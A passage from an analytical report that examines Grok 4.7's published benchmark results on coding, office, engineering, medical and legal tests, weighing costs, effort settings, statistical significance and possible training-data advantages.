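Cursor says CursorBench 4.0 consists of "ambiguous, multi-file tasks from real Cursor sessions". The most detailed account of how the company collects such tasks concerns version 3, from March. *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026), citing the Cursor researcher Sasha Rush, reports that Cursor's engineers record the questions they put to a coding agent and the pull requests (proposed sets of code changes) they submit as answers. After some cleaning, these become the benchmark. Cursor keeps the requests short and vague because developers write to agents that way. A task might say little more than "checkout is slow on phones, fix it", leaving the agent to work out which files are involved.

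Cursor finds tasks with a tool called Cursor Blame and replaces them regularly, so that models are less likely to have seen them in training, according to TestingCatalog's *Cursor debuts CursorBench-3 to evaluate coding agents*.

Cursor uses another AI agent as the grader because a vague request can have several good answers, and the grader can accept solutions other than the engineer's. It also considers whether the new code follows the conventions of the existing program. This is closer to a colleague's review than a pass-or-fail test is. But the tasks come from private code, so outsiders can't check the grader's decisions.

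Version 3.0 of Cursor's benchmark covered edits, bug fixes and refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does). Versions 3.1 and 3.2 added planning, code review, instruction following and more advanced tool use. Version 4.0 added longer problems, in which an agent may have to investigate a fault, work out what the user meant, manage running jobs or keep to an existing design. Cursor's benchmark page doesn't give the number of tasks.

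The new version is much harder. On 21 August Musk celebrated Grok 4.6's first place on version 3.2, in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 tops CursorBench at $2.81 per task, far below rivals* (2026). The same model came out well below Opus 5 on 4.0:

| Model and setting | Score on 3.2 | Cost per task on 3.2 | Score on 4.0 | Cost per task on 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6, xhigh | 70.8% | $2.81 | 41.4% | $6.10 |
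| Claude Opus 5, max | 70.0% | $8.23 | 46.6% | $11.95 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 67.2% | $5.69 | 41.7% | $8.23 |

Grok 4.6 lost 29 points, while Opus 5 lost 23. Grok 4.6's cost per task more than doubled, while the costs of the other two rose by about 45%. Both changes fit the earlier complaint that Grok 4.6 often failed to finish long jobs.

### Scores and costs on CursorBench 4.0

Grok 4.7 scored 46.3% in SpaceXAI's launch table, compared with 40.4% for Grok 4.6, 41.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51.8% for Fable 5.1. The table omits Opus 5, which appears only in the accompanying chart. According to Cursor, Opus 5 scored 46.6% at its max setting, nearly the same as Grok 4.7.

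The chart plots score against cost per task and shows several points for each model, one per effort setting. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also records the settings separately for CursorBench, because each one makes a different tradeoff between score, cost and waiting time.

The average cost of $4.69 per task that Deutscher reported for Grok 4.7 is for the high setting, where the model scored 43.9%. The advertised score of 46.3% is for the xhigh setting, where a task cost $6.01. Dividing $4.69 by 0.463 gives about $10 per solved task, but no setting had both that cost and that score.

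| Model and setting | Score | Average cost per task | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, max | 51.8% | $17.28 | $33.36 |
| Fable 5.1, medium | 46.8% | $7.05 | $15.06 |
| Opus 5, max | 46.6% | $11.95 | $25.64 |
| **Grok 4.7, xhigh** | 46.3% | $6.01 | $12.98 |
| Fable 5.1, low | 45.1% | $5.44 | $12.06 |
| **Grok 4.7, high** | 43.9% | $4.69 | $10.68 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 41.7% | $8.23 | $19.74 |
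| **Grok 4.7, medium** | 41.6% | $3.49 | $8.39 |
| Grok 4.6, xhigh | 41.4% | $6.10 | $14.73 |
| Grok 4.6, high | 40.4% | $5.20 | $12.87 |
| **Grok 4.7, low** | 33.1% | $1.58 | $4.77 |

The last column is cost divided by score. This treats the score as the share of tasks solved, which is only an approximation if the grader gives partial credit.

The low setting looks like the best bargain by this measure because the tasks it solves are mostly easy. For a customer with harder work, the price of each additional solved task is a better guide. On 100 tasks, moving Grok 4.7 from high to xhigh adds $132 and solves 2.4 more tasks, or $55 for each extra one. Moving from Grok 4.7 at xhigh to Fable 5.1 at max adds $1,127 and solves 5.5 more, or about $205 each. That may still be worth paying if a failed task would take up an engineer's afternoon.

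Most of the cost of running Grok 4.7 comes from input tokens. Cursor lists about 70,000 tokens per task at xhigh, which would cost only 42 cents at SpaceXAI's standard output price even if all of them were output. The other $5.59 must be mostly for input, since the model took 88 steps on an average task and had to read the growing record at each one. Taking fewer steps would therefore save users more money than writing shorter replies.

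### Is it on the price-performance frontier?

SpaceXAI's claim was accurate against the four rivals in its chart: Fable 5.1, Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Sonnet 5, a cheaper Anthropic model. No setting of any rival was both cheaper and better than any setting of Grok 4.7.

The result is less impressive when the chart includes models that compete mainly on price. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 35.9% at its max setting for $1.03 per task, a higher score at a lower cost than Grok 4.7's low setting. Luna's price changed before CursorBench 4.0 was introduced, according to Cursor's changelog, so this was probably already true at launch. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 matched Grok 4.7's medium score of 41.6% for 85 cents less, although it may have been added to the table later. The frontier claim is therefore best supported for the high and xhigh settings.

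SpaceXAI also promised "half the price of comparable models" in its slogan. On this benchmark, Grok 4.7 cost $6.01, about half of Opus 5's $11.95, and scored slightly lower. Grok 4.7's medium setting matched Sol's best score for 42% of the cost.

The launch table shows Fable 5.1 only at max effort, where it's expensive, but customers who need only Grok 4.7's level of quality can run it at a lower effort setting. At medium effort, Fable 5.1 scored 46.8% for $7.05, so Grok 4.7 saved about 15% for practically the same result. At low effort, Fable 5.1 was cheaper than Grok 4.7 at xhigh and scored only 1.2 points lower. Fable's output tokens cost more than eight times as much as Grok's, but most of Grok's price advantage disappeared in the total cost per task.

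Grok 4.7 did not stay on the frontier for long. Cursor later added Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to the table. At high effort, it scored 56.0% for $3.97, almost ten points higher than Grok 4.7 at xhigh and a third cheaper. Anthropic's small Haiku 5.5 reached 48.4% for $1.12, and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash matched Grok 4.7's 46.3% for $0.80. By then, every setting of Grok 4.7 had at least one rival that scored higher and cost less.

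The cost figures changed when Cursor modified the instruction-following problems and gave agents more time in version 4.1. At xhigh, Grok 4.7's cost rose from $6.01 to $10.19 per task, and its score rose from 46.3% to 48.6%. The average number of steps rose from 88 to 110, which explains part of the cost increase. It can't explain all of it, because at the low setting the model took only two more steps and still cost 73% more.

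Caching may account for some of the difference. Model providers charge less for text their servers have recently processed and stored, and an agent rereads the same text many times. If less of that text qualifies for the discount, the bill can rise sharply even though the model does the same work. Cursor hasn't said whether this happened with Grok 4.7.

### Better, or only working longer?

The mismatched effort settings in the launch table exaggerate the improvement a little. Cursor's results make it possible to compare the two models at matching settings:

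| Setting | Grok 4.6 on 4.0 | Grok 4.7 on 4.0 | Grok 4.6 on 4.1 | Grok 4.7 on 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 33.4% | 33.1% | 33.1% | 31.5% |
| Medium | 36.1% | 41.6% | 38.9% | 42.5% |
| High | 40.4% | 43.9% | 41.3% | 46.0% |
| Xhigh | 41.4% | 46.3% | 44.3% | 48.6% |

On version 4.0, the gain at xhigh is 4.9 points rather than the 5.9 in SpaceXAI's table. In both versions, Grok 4.7 is ahead by 3.5 to 5.5 points at the three higher settings but has no advantage at low, so a user who chooses low effort to save money would gain nothing from the upgrade.

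This pattern suggests that the improvement depends on letting the model work longer. At xhigh effort on version 4.0, Grok 4.7 took 57% more steps than Grok 4.6. But extra steps can't fully explain the improvement, because Grok 4.7 at medium effort scored about the same as Grok 4.6 at xhigh while using a quarter fewer tokens and costing 43% less.

That last result did not hold in version 4.1, where Grok 4.6 at xhigh scored 44.3% for $5.26 and Grok 4.7 at medium scored 42.5% for $5.52. Grok 4.7's higher scores at matching settings look dependable, but the evidence that it gets more done for the same money is weaker.

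### How large a difference has to be

Cursor warns that small differences between scores may not be statistically meaningful. A benchmark is a sample of tasks, and another sample would give somewhat different scores. If a model solves a share *p* of *n* tasks, the standard error of its score, a measure of how much it would typically vary from sample to sample, is:

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

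For the gap between two models, the variances add:

standard error of the gap = √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) / *n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) / *n*)

As a rule of thumb, a gap has to be about twice its standard error before luck becomes an unlikely explanation.

Cursor doesn't say how many tasks CursorBench has, so outsiders can only calculate how many each lead would need to be statistically significant. Grok 4.7's 4.6-point lead over Sol would need about 890 tasks, its 5.9-point lead over Grok 4.6 in the launch table about 540, and Fable 5.1's 5.5-point lead over Grok 4.7 about 630. If CursorBench had 300 tasks, a gap would have to be nearly eight points to be significant. Opus 5's 0.3-point lead would need more than 200,000 tasks, so it isn't meaningful.

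These figures are somewhat too strict, because all the models attempt the same tasks. If two models tend to fail on the same ones, a hard sample lowers both scores and the gap between them changes less. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results, half as many tasks would be enough. Repeating the tasks also helps, because it reduces the effect of luck on the scores. Even so, it's safer to treat Grok 4.7, Opus 5 and Sol as in the same range than to rank them by a few points.

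### Cursor's stake in the result

SpaceX owns Cursor and so has an interest in Grok doing well, but there are reasons to doubt that Cursor manipulated the results. Cursor sells access to many models and needs to know which ones work. It runs all models through CursorBench, according to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, an article on how Cursor assessed Claude Fable 5. Musk was still promoting version 3.2 of the benchmark a week after SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, and Cursor then replaced it with a version on which Grok 4.6 lost first place.

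A bigger problem is that SpaceXAI, according to Musk, had already trained an earlier model on a lot of Cursor data. Cursor takes its test tasks from its own private code, which is a good protection against companies that have never seen that code but a much weaker one against SpaceXAI. Even if no test questions were in its training data, Grok could have an advantage, because the data might reflect the layout of the programs, the habits of the engineers who write the requests, or the kind of solution that Cursor's reviewers accept.

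Cursor disclosed a training-data advantage alongside its results for an earlier model, Grok 4.5, according to LLM Reference, a site that tracks model benchmarks. LLM Reference says those results are "not neutral winner evidence". The text of Cursor's 4.0 page has no similar warning for Grok 4.7, and the size of any advantage is unknown.

Some of the advantage could be useful to customers. A model that has learned how developers phrase vague requests will probably work better for Cursor's users, but a company that uses another editor or has very different code can't assume it would get the same benefit.

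### The missing comparison with GPT-6 Astra

SpaceXAI may have left GPT-6 Astra out of its CursorBench comparison because Cursor's tables for versions 4.0 and 4.1 include no GPT-6 models. That doesn't explain why SpaceXAI left it out of the other coding tests.

A fuller table would probably have made Grok 4.7 look worse. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 tied for first on both of its flagship indices, one of which is presumably for coding. Grok 4.7 matches or narrowly beats Sol on most of the coding tests, but Sol was no longer the model OpenAI's customers would compare it with.

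The rivals' effort settings are less of a concern. SpaceXAI showed each model at its highest setting, which is max for Sol and Fable 5.1 and xhigh for Grok 4.7. That's a fair way to compare the best each model can do, and it becomes misleading only when a reader combines those scores with a claim about price.

### DeepSWE

DeepSWE avoids several of CursorBench's problems. Datacurve, the company behind it, is not part of SpaceX. According to Epoch AI, the benchmark has 113 software engineering tasks drawn from 91 active open-source projects in five programming languages. Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects, so the answers are unlikely to be in a model's training data. A hand-written program checks what the finished code does, so different implementations can pass. The agents work without internet access.

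SpaceXAI reported that Grok 4.7 scored 71.0% on DeepSWE v1.1 at high effort, between Sol's 72.7% and Fable 5.1's 70.0%. Grok 4.6 scored 65.2% at the same effort. SpaceXAI doesn't explain why it used high for Grok 4.7 on this test and xhigh on the rest. The choice probably matters little, because Artificial Analysis also got 65% for Grok 4.6 at xhigh in *Grok BuildとOpencode*, a comparison of two coding harnesses.

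The 5.8-point gain is equivalent to six or seven of the 113 tasks. By the formula above, a gap on a benchmark this size should be about 12 points before it is enough evidence of a real difference by itself. Testers can narrow that margin by running the tasks several times, and DeepSWE's public leaderboard uses four runs. The improvement over Grok 4.6 is probably real, since CursorBench also shows one, but DeepSWE alone doesn't establish it. Sol, Grok 4.7 and Fable 5.1 are within 2.7 points of one another, which is too close to rank them.

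Fable 5.1 leads on CursorBench but not on DeepSWE. This may be because DeepSWE's tasks are no longer hard enough to separate the best models, or because Fable 5.1's strengths matter less when the request is precise and a program checks the answer.

### Terminal-Bench 4.0

The strongest evidence of progress comes from Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which an agent works through a terminal and automated tests check whether it succeeded. The 66 tasks, such as "live-database-cutover", "payments-pipeline-fix" and "medical-claims-processing", cover system administration, security, machine learning and scientific computing as well as ordinary programming.

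This version of Terminal-Bench removes tasks that had become too easy and adjusts the time, memory and processing power allowed for the rest. As a result, fewer agents fail because they run out of time or hit a technical error, so scores depend more on the agent's ability and less on the computer it runs on.

In SpaceXAI's results, Grok 4.7 scored 38.0% and Grok 4.6 scored 20.3%, a difference of about twelve solved tasks out of 66. Sol scored 37.3% and Fable 5.1 scored 57.9%.

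| Comparison | Gap | Gap needed to count on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 over Grok 4.6 | 17.7 points | 15 points |
| Fable 5.1 over Grok 4.7 | 19.9 points | 17 points |
| Grok 4.7 over Sol | 0.7 points | 17 points |

Grok 4.7's gain is large enough to count even on such a small benchmark, and so is Fable 5.1's lead.

Extra thinking is unlikely to explain the gain, despite the mismatch in effort settings. In its harness comparison, Artificial Analysis ran Grok 4.6 at xhigh on the same 66 tasks, and the model scored 18%, slightly less than SpaceXAI had reported for it at high. More effort evidently did not help the old model with this kind of work, so the gain probably came from the new base model, the longer reinforcement learning or both.

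The model improved most on the kind of long jobs that SpaceXAI emphasized in training, but it still failed more than 60% of them.

### The Coding Agent Index at launch

Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into its Coding Agent Index and runs the tests itself. Version 1.5, used from September to October, averaged scores on DeepSWE v1.1, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and SWE-Atlas-QnA. SWE-Atlas-QnA has 124 questions about how existing programs work. The agent has to trace the relevant code and explain it, and its answer counts as correct only if it satisfies every item on a checklist.

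Grok 4.6 scored 47 on that version, with 65%, 18% and 58% on its three parts. Grok 4.7 would score 56 or 57, based on SpaceXAI's own results for the first two parts and assuming 58% to 63% on the third. That would be a gain of about nine or ten points, six or seven of them from Terminal-Bench.

Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* describes eight versions of the index between May and November, and in October the company began replacing parts of it. Comparing scores across versions is therefore not a reliable way to tell whether Grok improved or got worse. In Artificial Analysis' *CodexとGrok Build*, Grok 4.5 has a score of 64 on version 1.4. Grok 4.6 scored 47 on version 1.5, and Grok 4.7 scored 42 on version 2.1.

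The tests in the index became harder. Grok 4.5 scored 84% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which was part of version 1.4. Version 1.5 replaced it with Terminal-Bench 4.0, on which Grok 4.6, a stronger model, scored only 18%. Version 2.0 replaced DeepSWE with FrontierCode, another software engineering benchmark, which Artificial Analysis upgraded in version 2.1. Grok 4.7 scored 71% on DeepSWE but 30% on the current FrontierCode. Each benchmark makes up a third of the index, so replacing DeepSWE with the current FrontierCode lowers Grok 4.7's total by almost 14 points.

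Two models can be compared fairly only if both were tested on the same version of the test. Adding a fixed number of points to the newer scores wouldn't correct for a change of version, because the change affects some models more than others.

### Version 2.1 of the index

FrontierCode has 132 tasks, each a change to a real open-source program. The grading is meant to assess whether the program's maintainers would accept the change. A change with a serious fault scores zero, and an acceptable one scores between 70% and 100%, depending on its quality. An agent also scores zero if it looks up the published solution. Cognition, which made the test, sells a coding agent called Devin and so competes with Cursor and SpaceXAI. Different organizations made the tests in the other two parts.

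Artificial Analysis' *Claude Code vs. Grok Build* gives these results for Grok 4.7 and two Anthropic models, including Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released after Grok 4.7:

| | Grok 4.7, xhigh | Fable 5.1, max | Fable 5.2, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding Agent Index v2.1 | 42 | 52 | 58 |
| FrontierCode-AA 2.0 | 30 | 33 | 49 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 32 | 58 | 64 |
| SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA | 63 | 66 | 62 |
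| Cost per task | $15.35 | $11.70 | $7.51 |
| Tokens per task | 17.1 million | 6.7 million | 5.1 million |

Grok 4.7 explains existing code about as well as either Anthropic model, and is close to Fable 5.1 at making changes that a maintainer would accept. Nearly all of the ten-point gap between it and Fable 5.1 comes from the terminal tasks, where Grok 4.7 has improved most but is still far behind. It is far behind Fable 5.2 on both the terminal tasks and the FrontierCode tasks.

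The index has 322 tasks in three groups, so a gap between two models should be about eight points before it is meaningful on its own. The gaps between Grok 4.7 and both Fable models are large enough, but its two-point lead over GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is too small. Artificial Analysis' *Grok Build vs. OpenCode* puts GLM-5.3's cost at $5.41 per task, about a third of Grok's. Artificial Analysis' *Grok Build vs. Kimi Code CLI* gives Kimi K3.1 Pro, a later Chinese model, a score of 49.

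Each company's model ran in a different harness, so part of the gap could come from the software around it. Artificial Analysis also ran two other models in several harnesses. GLM-5.3-Flash scored 39 in Claude Code and 35 in Grok Build, while GPT-6 Luna scored 22 in Claude Code and 25 in Grok Build. If the harness changes scores by three or four points in either direction, it can't explain the 16-point gap to Fable 5.2 or most of the ten-point gap to Fable 5.1.

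The costs are harder to reconcile with CursorBench. In Cursor's test, each task cost nearly three times as much with Fable 5.1 at max as with Grok 4.7 at xhigh. In this test, Fable 5.1 was both cheaper and better, so Grok 4.7 was behind the frontier at release, even counting only models that customers could already buy.

That can happen because Grok 4.7 used more than two and a half times as many tokens as Fable 5.1. Counting everything it read and wrote, Grok cost about 90 cents per million tokens, compared with $1.75 for Fable. Part of the extra token use may come from Grok Build, since GPT-6 Luna used 48% more tokens there than in Claude Code, though GLM-5.3-Flash used only 11% more. Grok 4.7 may also be more economical in Cursor's own harness, on the kind of requests Cursor's engineers write. A company that plans to run it anywhere else should measure the cost on its own code before relying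 on SpaceXAI's chart.

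## How well it does on office and professional work

At launch, Grok 4.7 was nearly as good as Claude Fable 5.1 at producing office documents. It beat both rivals in SpaceXAI's main table at legal work and electrical engineering but was behind both in medicine. Outside testers have since backed up the legal result, but one also found that Grok 4.7's legal documents contain far more serious factual errors than those of OpenAI's models.

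### How AA-Briefcase works

The main office-work score in SpaceXAI's table comes from AA-Briefcase, an Artificial Analysis benchmark with 91 tasks across four simulated business projects in data science, product management, banking operations and strategy for heavy industry. Each project spans several weeks, with up to five tasks a week. An agent might have to produce a financial model, a board presentation or a design mock-up.

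Experts from companies such as Google and McKinsey spent months writing the tasks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026). The project folders hold nearly 2,000 files, including exports with more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages, and some of the material conflicts. Suppose an agent has to forecast next year's sales. The sales spreadsheet counts customers one way, but a manager changed the definition in an email two weeks earlier. If the agent reads only the spreadsheet, its forecast will look neat but contain the wrong numbers.

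SpaceXAI labels this test "multi-hour office work", presumably referring to the hours a person would need. In June, Artificial Analysis found that the leading models took around 20 minutes per task. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, models do each task in a separate run, and for later weeks they may receive standard versions of the earlier work instead of their own. A mistake in week one therefore can't spoil week four the way it could in a real project. The test mainly measures how well a model finds and combines scattered information, and it is weak evidence that a model can stay on course for days.

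Artificial Analysis grades each document in three ways. It checks the document against a rubric of pass-or-fail requirements, such as using the right evidence and reaching the right conclusion. A judge then compares the document with another model's, once to pick the one with the better analysis and once to pick the one that looks more professional.

The judges are language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If they score their own companies' models too generously, Grok 4.7 would be at a disadvantage, because SpaceXAI has no model on the panels. A more serious limit is that the rubric judges are given the finished document but not the files behind it, so they can catch any error the rubric covers but may miss an invented fact elsewhere in the report.

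### From ratings to win rates

Artificial Analysis combines the three kinds of grading into one Elo rating. Elo ratings come from chess, and only the gap between two of them has a meaning. For models A and B with ratings *R*ₐ and *R*ᵦ:

expected win rate of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ᵦ − *R*ₐ) / 400))

Equal ratings give each model an expected win rate of 50%, and a 400-point lead gives odds of ten to one. In SpaceXAI's table, Grok 4.7 has 1,657 points and Grok 4.6 has 1,546, a 111-point gap that gives Grok 4.7 an expected win rate of about 65%. Its expected win rate is 47% against Fable 5.1 (1,678 points) and 73% against GPT-5.6 Sol (1,487 points).

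If a manager commissioned the same hundred reports from Grok 4.7 and Fable 5.1, Grok's report would be better about 47 times. Few customers would notice that difference. The gain over Grok 4.6 is much easier to see, although SpaceXAI again compared the new model at its xhigh setting with the old one at high.

These percentages are slightly too tidy. Artificial Analysis fits the ratings with a method called Crowd-BT, which allows for judges that sometimes pick the worse document. If *p* is the win rate from the formula above and *q* is how often a judge picks correctly, then:

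share of verdicts for A = *q* × *p* + (1 − *q*) × (1 − *p*)

If judges are right 90% of the time, a model with a true win rate of 65% would win about 62% of the verdicts. The combined rating also includes matches that no judge decided, because Artificial Analysis compares two models' rubric scores to produce wins and losses.

A model can have a high rating and still produce documents that aren't good enough to use. Artificial Analysis sets GPT-5.5 at medium effort to 1,000 points, so Grok 4.7's rating implies that it should beat that model about 98% of the time. But in June, the benchmark's leader, Claude Fable 5, met every rubric requirement on only 3% of tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met more than half of the requirements. The stronger models passed about 40% of the checks that required five or more files, compared with about 55% of those that required only the instructions.

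SpaceXAI published only the combined rating, and wrote that Grok 4.7 is better at "creating documents and presentations". Some of that improvement could come from more careful checking. In June, the models that inspected their finished pages most often produced the best-looking documents. Claude Fable 5 did so 21 times per task on average, while Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely did. Digital Matters reported that Grok 4.7 also writes far more per task than Grok 4.6, so customers pay for at least part of the improvement.

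Ratings shift as new models join. By early December, Fable 5.1 had slipped from 1,678 to 1,669 in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, and Grok 4.7 was outside the top fifteen, where the lowest rating was 1,653. Grok 4.7 could have dropped out without getting any worse, since a nine-point drop like Fable's would leave it at 1,648. The new leader, Claude Sonnet 5.5, had 1,811, and Grok 4.7 would beat it less than 30% of the time.

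### GDPval, and why Grok 4.6 seemed to lose 148 points

OpenAI built GDPval from tasks in 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and financial analysts. An average task takes an expert about seven hours. The model gets a request and any reference files, and has to return finished files such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. Artificial Analysis runs 220 of the tasks, lets models search the web, and has a judge choose between two anonymous submissions.

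| Model and setting | GDPval rating in SpaceXAI's chart | Grok 4.7's expected win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, max | 1,735 | 44% |
| **Grok 4.7, xhigh** | 1,695 | |
| Grok 4.6, high | 1,605 | 63% |
| GPT-6 Astra, max | 1,542 | 71% |

Grok 4.7's GDPval rating of 1,695 is almost certainly on a different scale from the 1,753 that Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Grok 4.6 in August, so the lower number doesn't show that the new model is worse. The August rating comes from version 2 of Artificial Analysis' test, which put the work of human experts at about 1,000, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. Version 2.1 instead fixes one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1,600.

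SpaceXAI's chart doesn't name a version, but it rates Grok 4.6 at 1,605, which is 148 points lower than forty days earlier. The model hadn't changed, so the drop must come from a change in the scale. Moving the zero point of an Elo scale changes every rating but leaves win rates the same. Version 2.1 also calculates ratings in a new way, so the gaps between models can grow or shrink slightly, and subtracting 148 from every August rating wouldn't convert them accurately. It is safer to compare Grok 4.7 with Grok 4.6 in the same chart, where Grok 4.7 leads by 90 points.

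Grok 4.6's AA-Briefcase score also changed, but by less. It was 1,577 points in August and 1,546 in SpaceXAI's table, because Artificial Analysis calculates the ratings differently in version 1.1.

GPT-6 Astra is surprisingly at the bottom of the chart, even though it tied for first on Artificial Analysis' overall index. OpenAI's models seem to do worse when judges compare documents side by side. None of them was in the AA-Briefcase top fifteen in December. Grok 4.7's large lead over GPT-6 Astra on GDPval is therefore less impressive than it looks, and Fable 5.1 is a tougher comparison. SpaceXAI's claim that Grok 4.7 "performs comparably to other frontier models" is fair when it is compared with Fable.

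AA-Briefcase is better evidence than the GDPval results. Artificial Analysis keeps all 91 AA-Briefcase tasks private, along with the project files and rubrics, so SpaceXAI is very unlikely to have produced the ratings itself or trained the model on the answers. The GDPval tasks that Artificial Analysis uses are public.

### Electrical engineering

EEBench tests agents on electrical engineering. Deutscher described it as a test of chip design, but its makers have also used it to examine OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Astra can design a complete circuit board in KiCad, a circuit-design program. To design a board, the agent starts with a schematic, a diagram showing how the parts connect. It then has to place every part on the board and draw the copper tracks between them. One missing connection can make the board useless.

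On the only engineering test outside software for which SpaceXAI published results, the company reported 64.0% for Grok 4.7, 56.4% for Fable 5.1, 53.0% for Grok 4.6 and 39.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Deutscher, GPT-6 Astra did better than Grok 4.7, so Musk's boast about real-world engineering did not hold up on this test.

The announcement doesn't explain how EEBench is scored or how many tasks it has. If each task is pass or fail, it would take about 160 tasks to distinguish the 11-point gain over Grok 4.6 from chance, and about 330 to do the same for the lead over Fable 5.1.

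### Clinical questions

In HealthBench Professional, the model has to write the next reply in each of 525 conversations. The benchmark is related to OpenAI's HealthBench, for which doctors wrote the rubrics. As an invented example, a doctor might ask what dose of an antibiotic to give a patient with failing kidneys. The rubric could award points for lowering the dose, asking about the latest kidney test and warning about another drug the patient takes.

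The score is the share of available points, adjusted for length so that a model can't gain points just by writing more. A reply can earn most of its points and still leave out an important warning, so Grok 4.7's 56.7% is not the share of its answers that were safe to follow.

Medicine is the only subject in SpaceXAI's main table in which Grok 4.7 trails both rivals. Sol scored 60.5% and Fable 5.1 scored 62.1%. Grok 4.6 scored 48.5%, so SpaceXAI closed a good part of the gap in one release. When Artificial Analysis runs this benchmark, it uses an OpenAI model as the grader, which could conceivably help Sol but would not explain Fable 5.1's lead.

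### Legal work

Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, built the Legal Agent Benchmark. In one published example, a client is buying a company, and the agent has to read that company's contracts and an internal memo. It looks for change-of-control clauses, which may let a customer or lender end its contract if the company is sold, and writes a report for the lawyers working on the deal.

A language model then checks the report against a list of criteria. Mercor's *Harvey LAB* describes a task with 57 criteria covering nine legal issues. The agent must meet all 57 to pass and gets no partial credit. Mercor justifies this by saying that a memo that misses one important issue can change the economics of a deal.

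As a result, every model scores low. If the items were independent, a model would have to get each one right about 97% of the time to pass a 57-item task one time in five. *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026), which gave the first results for Artificial Analysis' version of the test in July, reported that 13 of the 28 models passed no tasks.

SpaceXAI reported 19.6% for Grok 4.7, 15.8% for Grok 4.6, 6.7% for Fable 5.1 and 2.5% for Sol. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) put Grok 4.7 at 18.3% on 19 November, in an outside run that used Harvey's own tools and grading method on 120 private tasks. Two judges grade every task, so 18.3% corresponds to 44 passes out of 240 verdicts, and SpaceXAI's 19.6% would correspond to 47. A difference of three verdicts could easily be due to chance.

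In Vals AI's results, the newer Claude Fable 5.2 scored only 5.0% and GPT-6 Astra 7.1%. Fable models do badly on this test as Harvey grades it, so their low scores are not a sign that SpaceXAI handicapped its rivals.

SpaceXAI's comparison still favors Grok 4.7 because it leaves out Claude Opus 5. In Mercor's run, which included Grok 4.5 but neither of its successors, Opus 5 scored 17.8%, Fable 5 14.4%, Grok 4.5 10.7% and Sol 2.7%. Mercor may have set up the test differently, so these scores aren't directly comparable with SpaceXAI's, but they suggest that Opus 5 was Grok 4.7's main rival and that the two were close.

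Artificial Analysis has a stricter version that also checks for hallucinations, which are statements that the source documents don't support. A single hallucination that would mislead a reader on a point of substance reduces the task's score to zero. On 10 October, DoNews' *Grok 4.7 在 Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 上排名第一* reported that Grok 4.7 ranked first on this version, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

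Grok 4.7 has since fallen to eighth, with 9.4%, in Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*. All seven entries above it are for models released in October or November, so this ranking is consistent with the earlier one. Grok 4.7 is also one of the three judges on this version. This is probably less of a problem than it sounds, because Artificial Analysis says it found little sign of judges favouring their own work, and it averages all three judges' scores.

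Vals AI and Artificial Analysis run the test differently, so the 9.4% and 18.3% results don't conflict. Vals AI doesn't score a task as zero for hallucinations, and it gives the models Harvey's ready-made instructions for working with Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. Artificial Analysis left those instructions out of its original version and uses different judges. Vals AI warns readers not to compare the two results.

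### Does 19.6% mean five runs per success?

Cross's figure of five runs per good legal result (1 ÷ 0.196) assumes that the runs are independent and that someone can tell when a run has succeeded.

Even if the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in five is only about 66% (1 − 0.804⁵). A firm that wanted to be 90% sure of at least one success would need eleven runs.

If some tasks are much easier for the model than others, retrying helps less. The patterns below all produce a score of 19.6%:

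| How success is spread over the tasks | Share solved in one run | Share solved within five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Every task has a 19.6% chance | 19.6% | 66% |
| Half have a 39.2% chance, half have none | 19.6% | 46% |
| About a fifth always succeed, the rest never do | 19.6% | 19.6% |

The truth is probably somewhere between the first row and the last. Vals AI found that models passed 30.5% of energy and natural-resources tasks on average, compared with about 12% of all tasks on its leaderboard. Artificial Analysis' figures also suggest that Grok 4.7's failures are concentrated in certain tasks. The model met 92.8% of the criteria. If every task had 57 criteria and the misses fell at random, it would pass only about 1.4% of the tasks, but it passed 9.4% even with the extra penalty for hallucinations. Differences in rubric length explain some of that gap, but a model that gets some tasks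 entirely right and makes several mistakes on others would produce the same pattern.

It is also hard to tell when a run has succeeded. A programmer can often run a test to find out whether code works, but a law firm has no 57-item answer key for checking a draft. Suppose a lawyer accepts every good draft and rejects 80% of the faulty ones. Only 55% of the accepted drafts will be good. If the lawyer rejects 95% of the faulty drafts, the share rises to 83%, which is still low for work that clients rely on.

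Artificial Analysis measured a cost of $8.20 per legal task for Grok 4.7, so five runs would cost $41, less than a lawyer would charge for a short amount of work. The larger expense is paying a lawyer to read five long reports closely enough to choose between them. A typical draft meets more than nine in ten criteria, so most firms would do better to have a lawyer repair one draft than to generate four more.

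Cross's number also depends on the grader. At Artificial Analysis' 9.4%, the same division gives nearly eleven runs. The benchmark does show that a customer can't expect a finished legal document from Grok 4.7 on the first attempt, and that in September the same was true of every other model.

### What outside testers found

SpaceXAI's scores for electrical engineering and medicine lack the kind of outside check that exists for law. Tax is a useful addition because SpaceXAI didn't select it. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, an agent must review a client's records, find problems the client may have missed and prepare the tax work. An attempt passes if it scores at least 95% on the rubric, a slightly looser standard than Harvey's.

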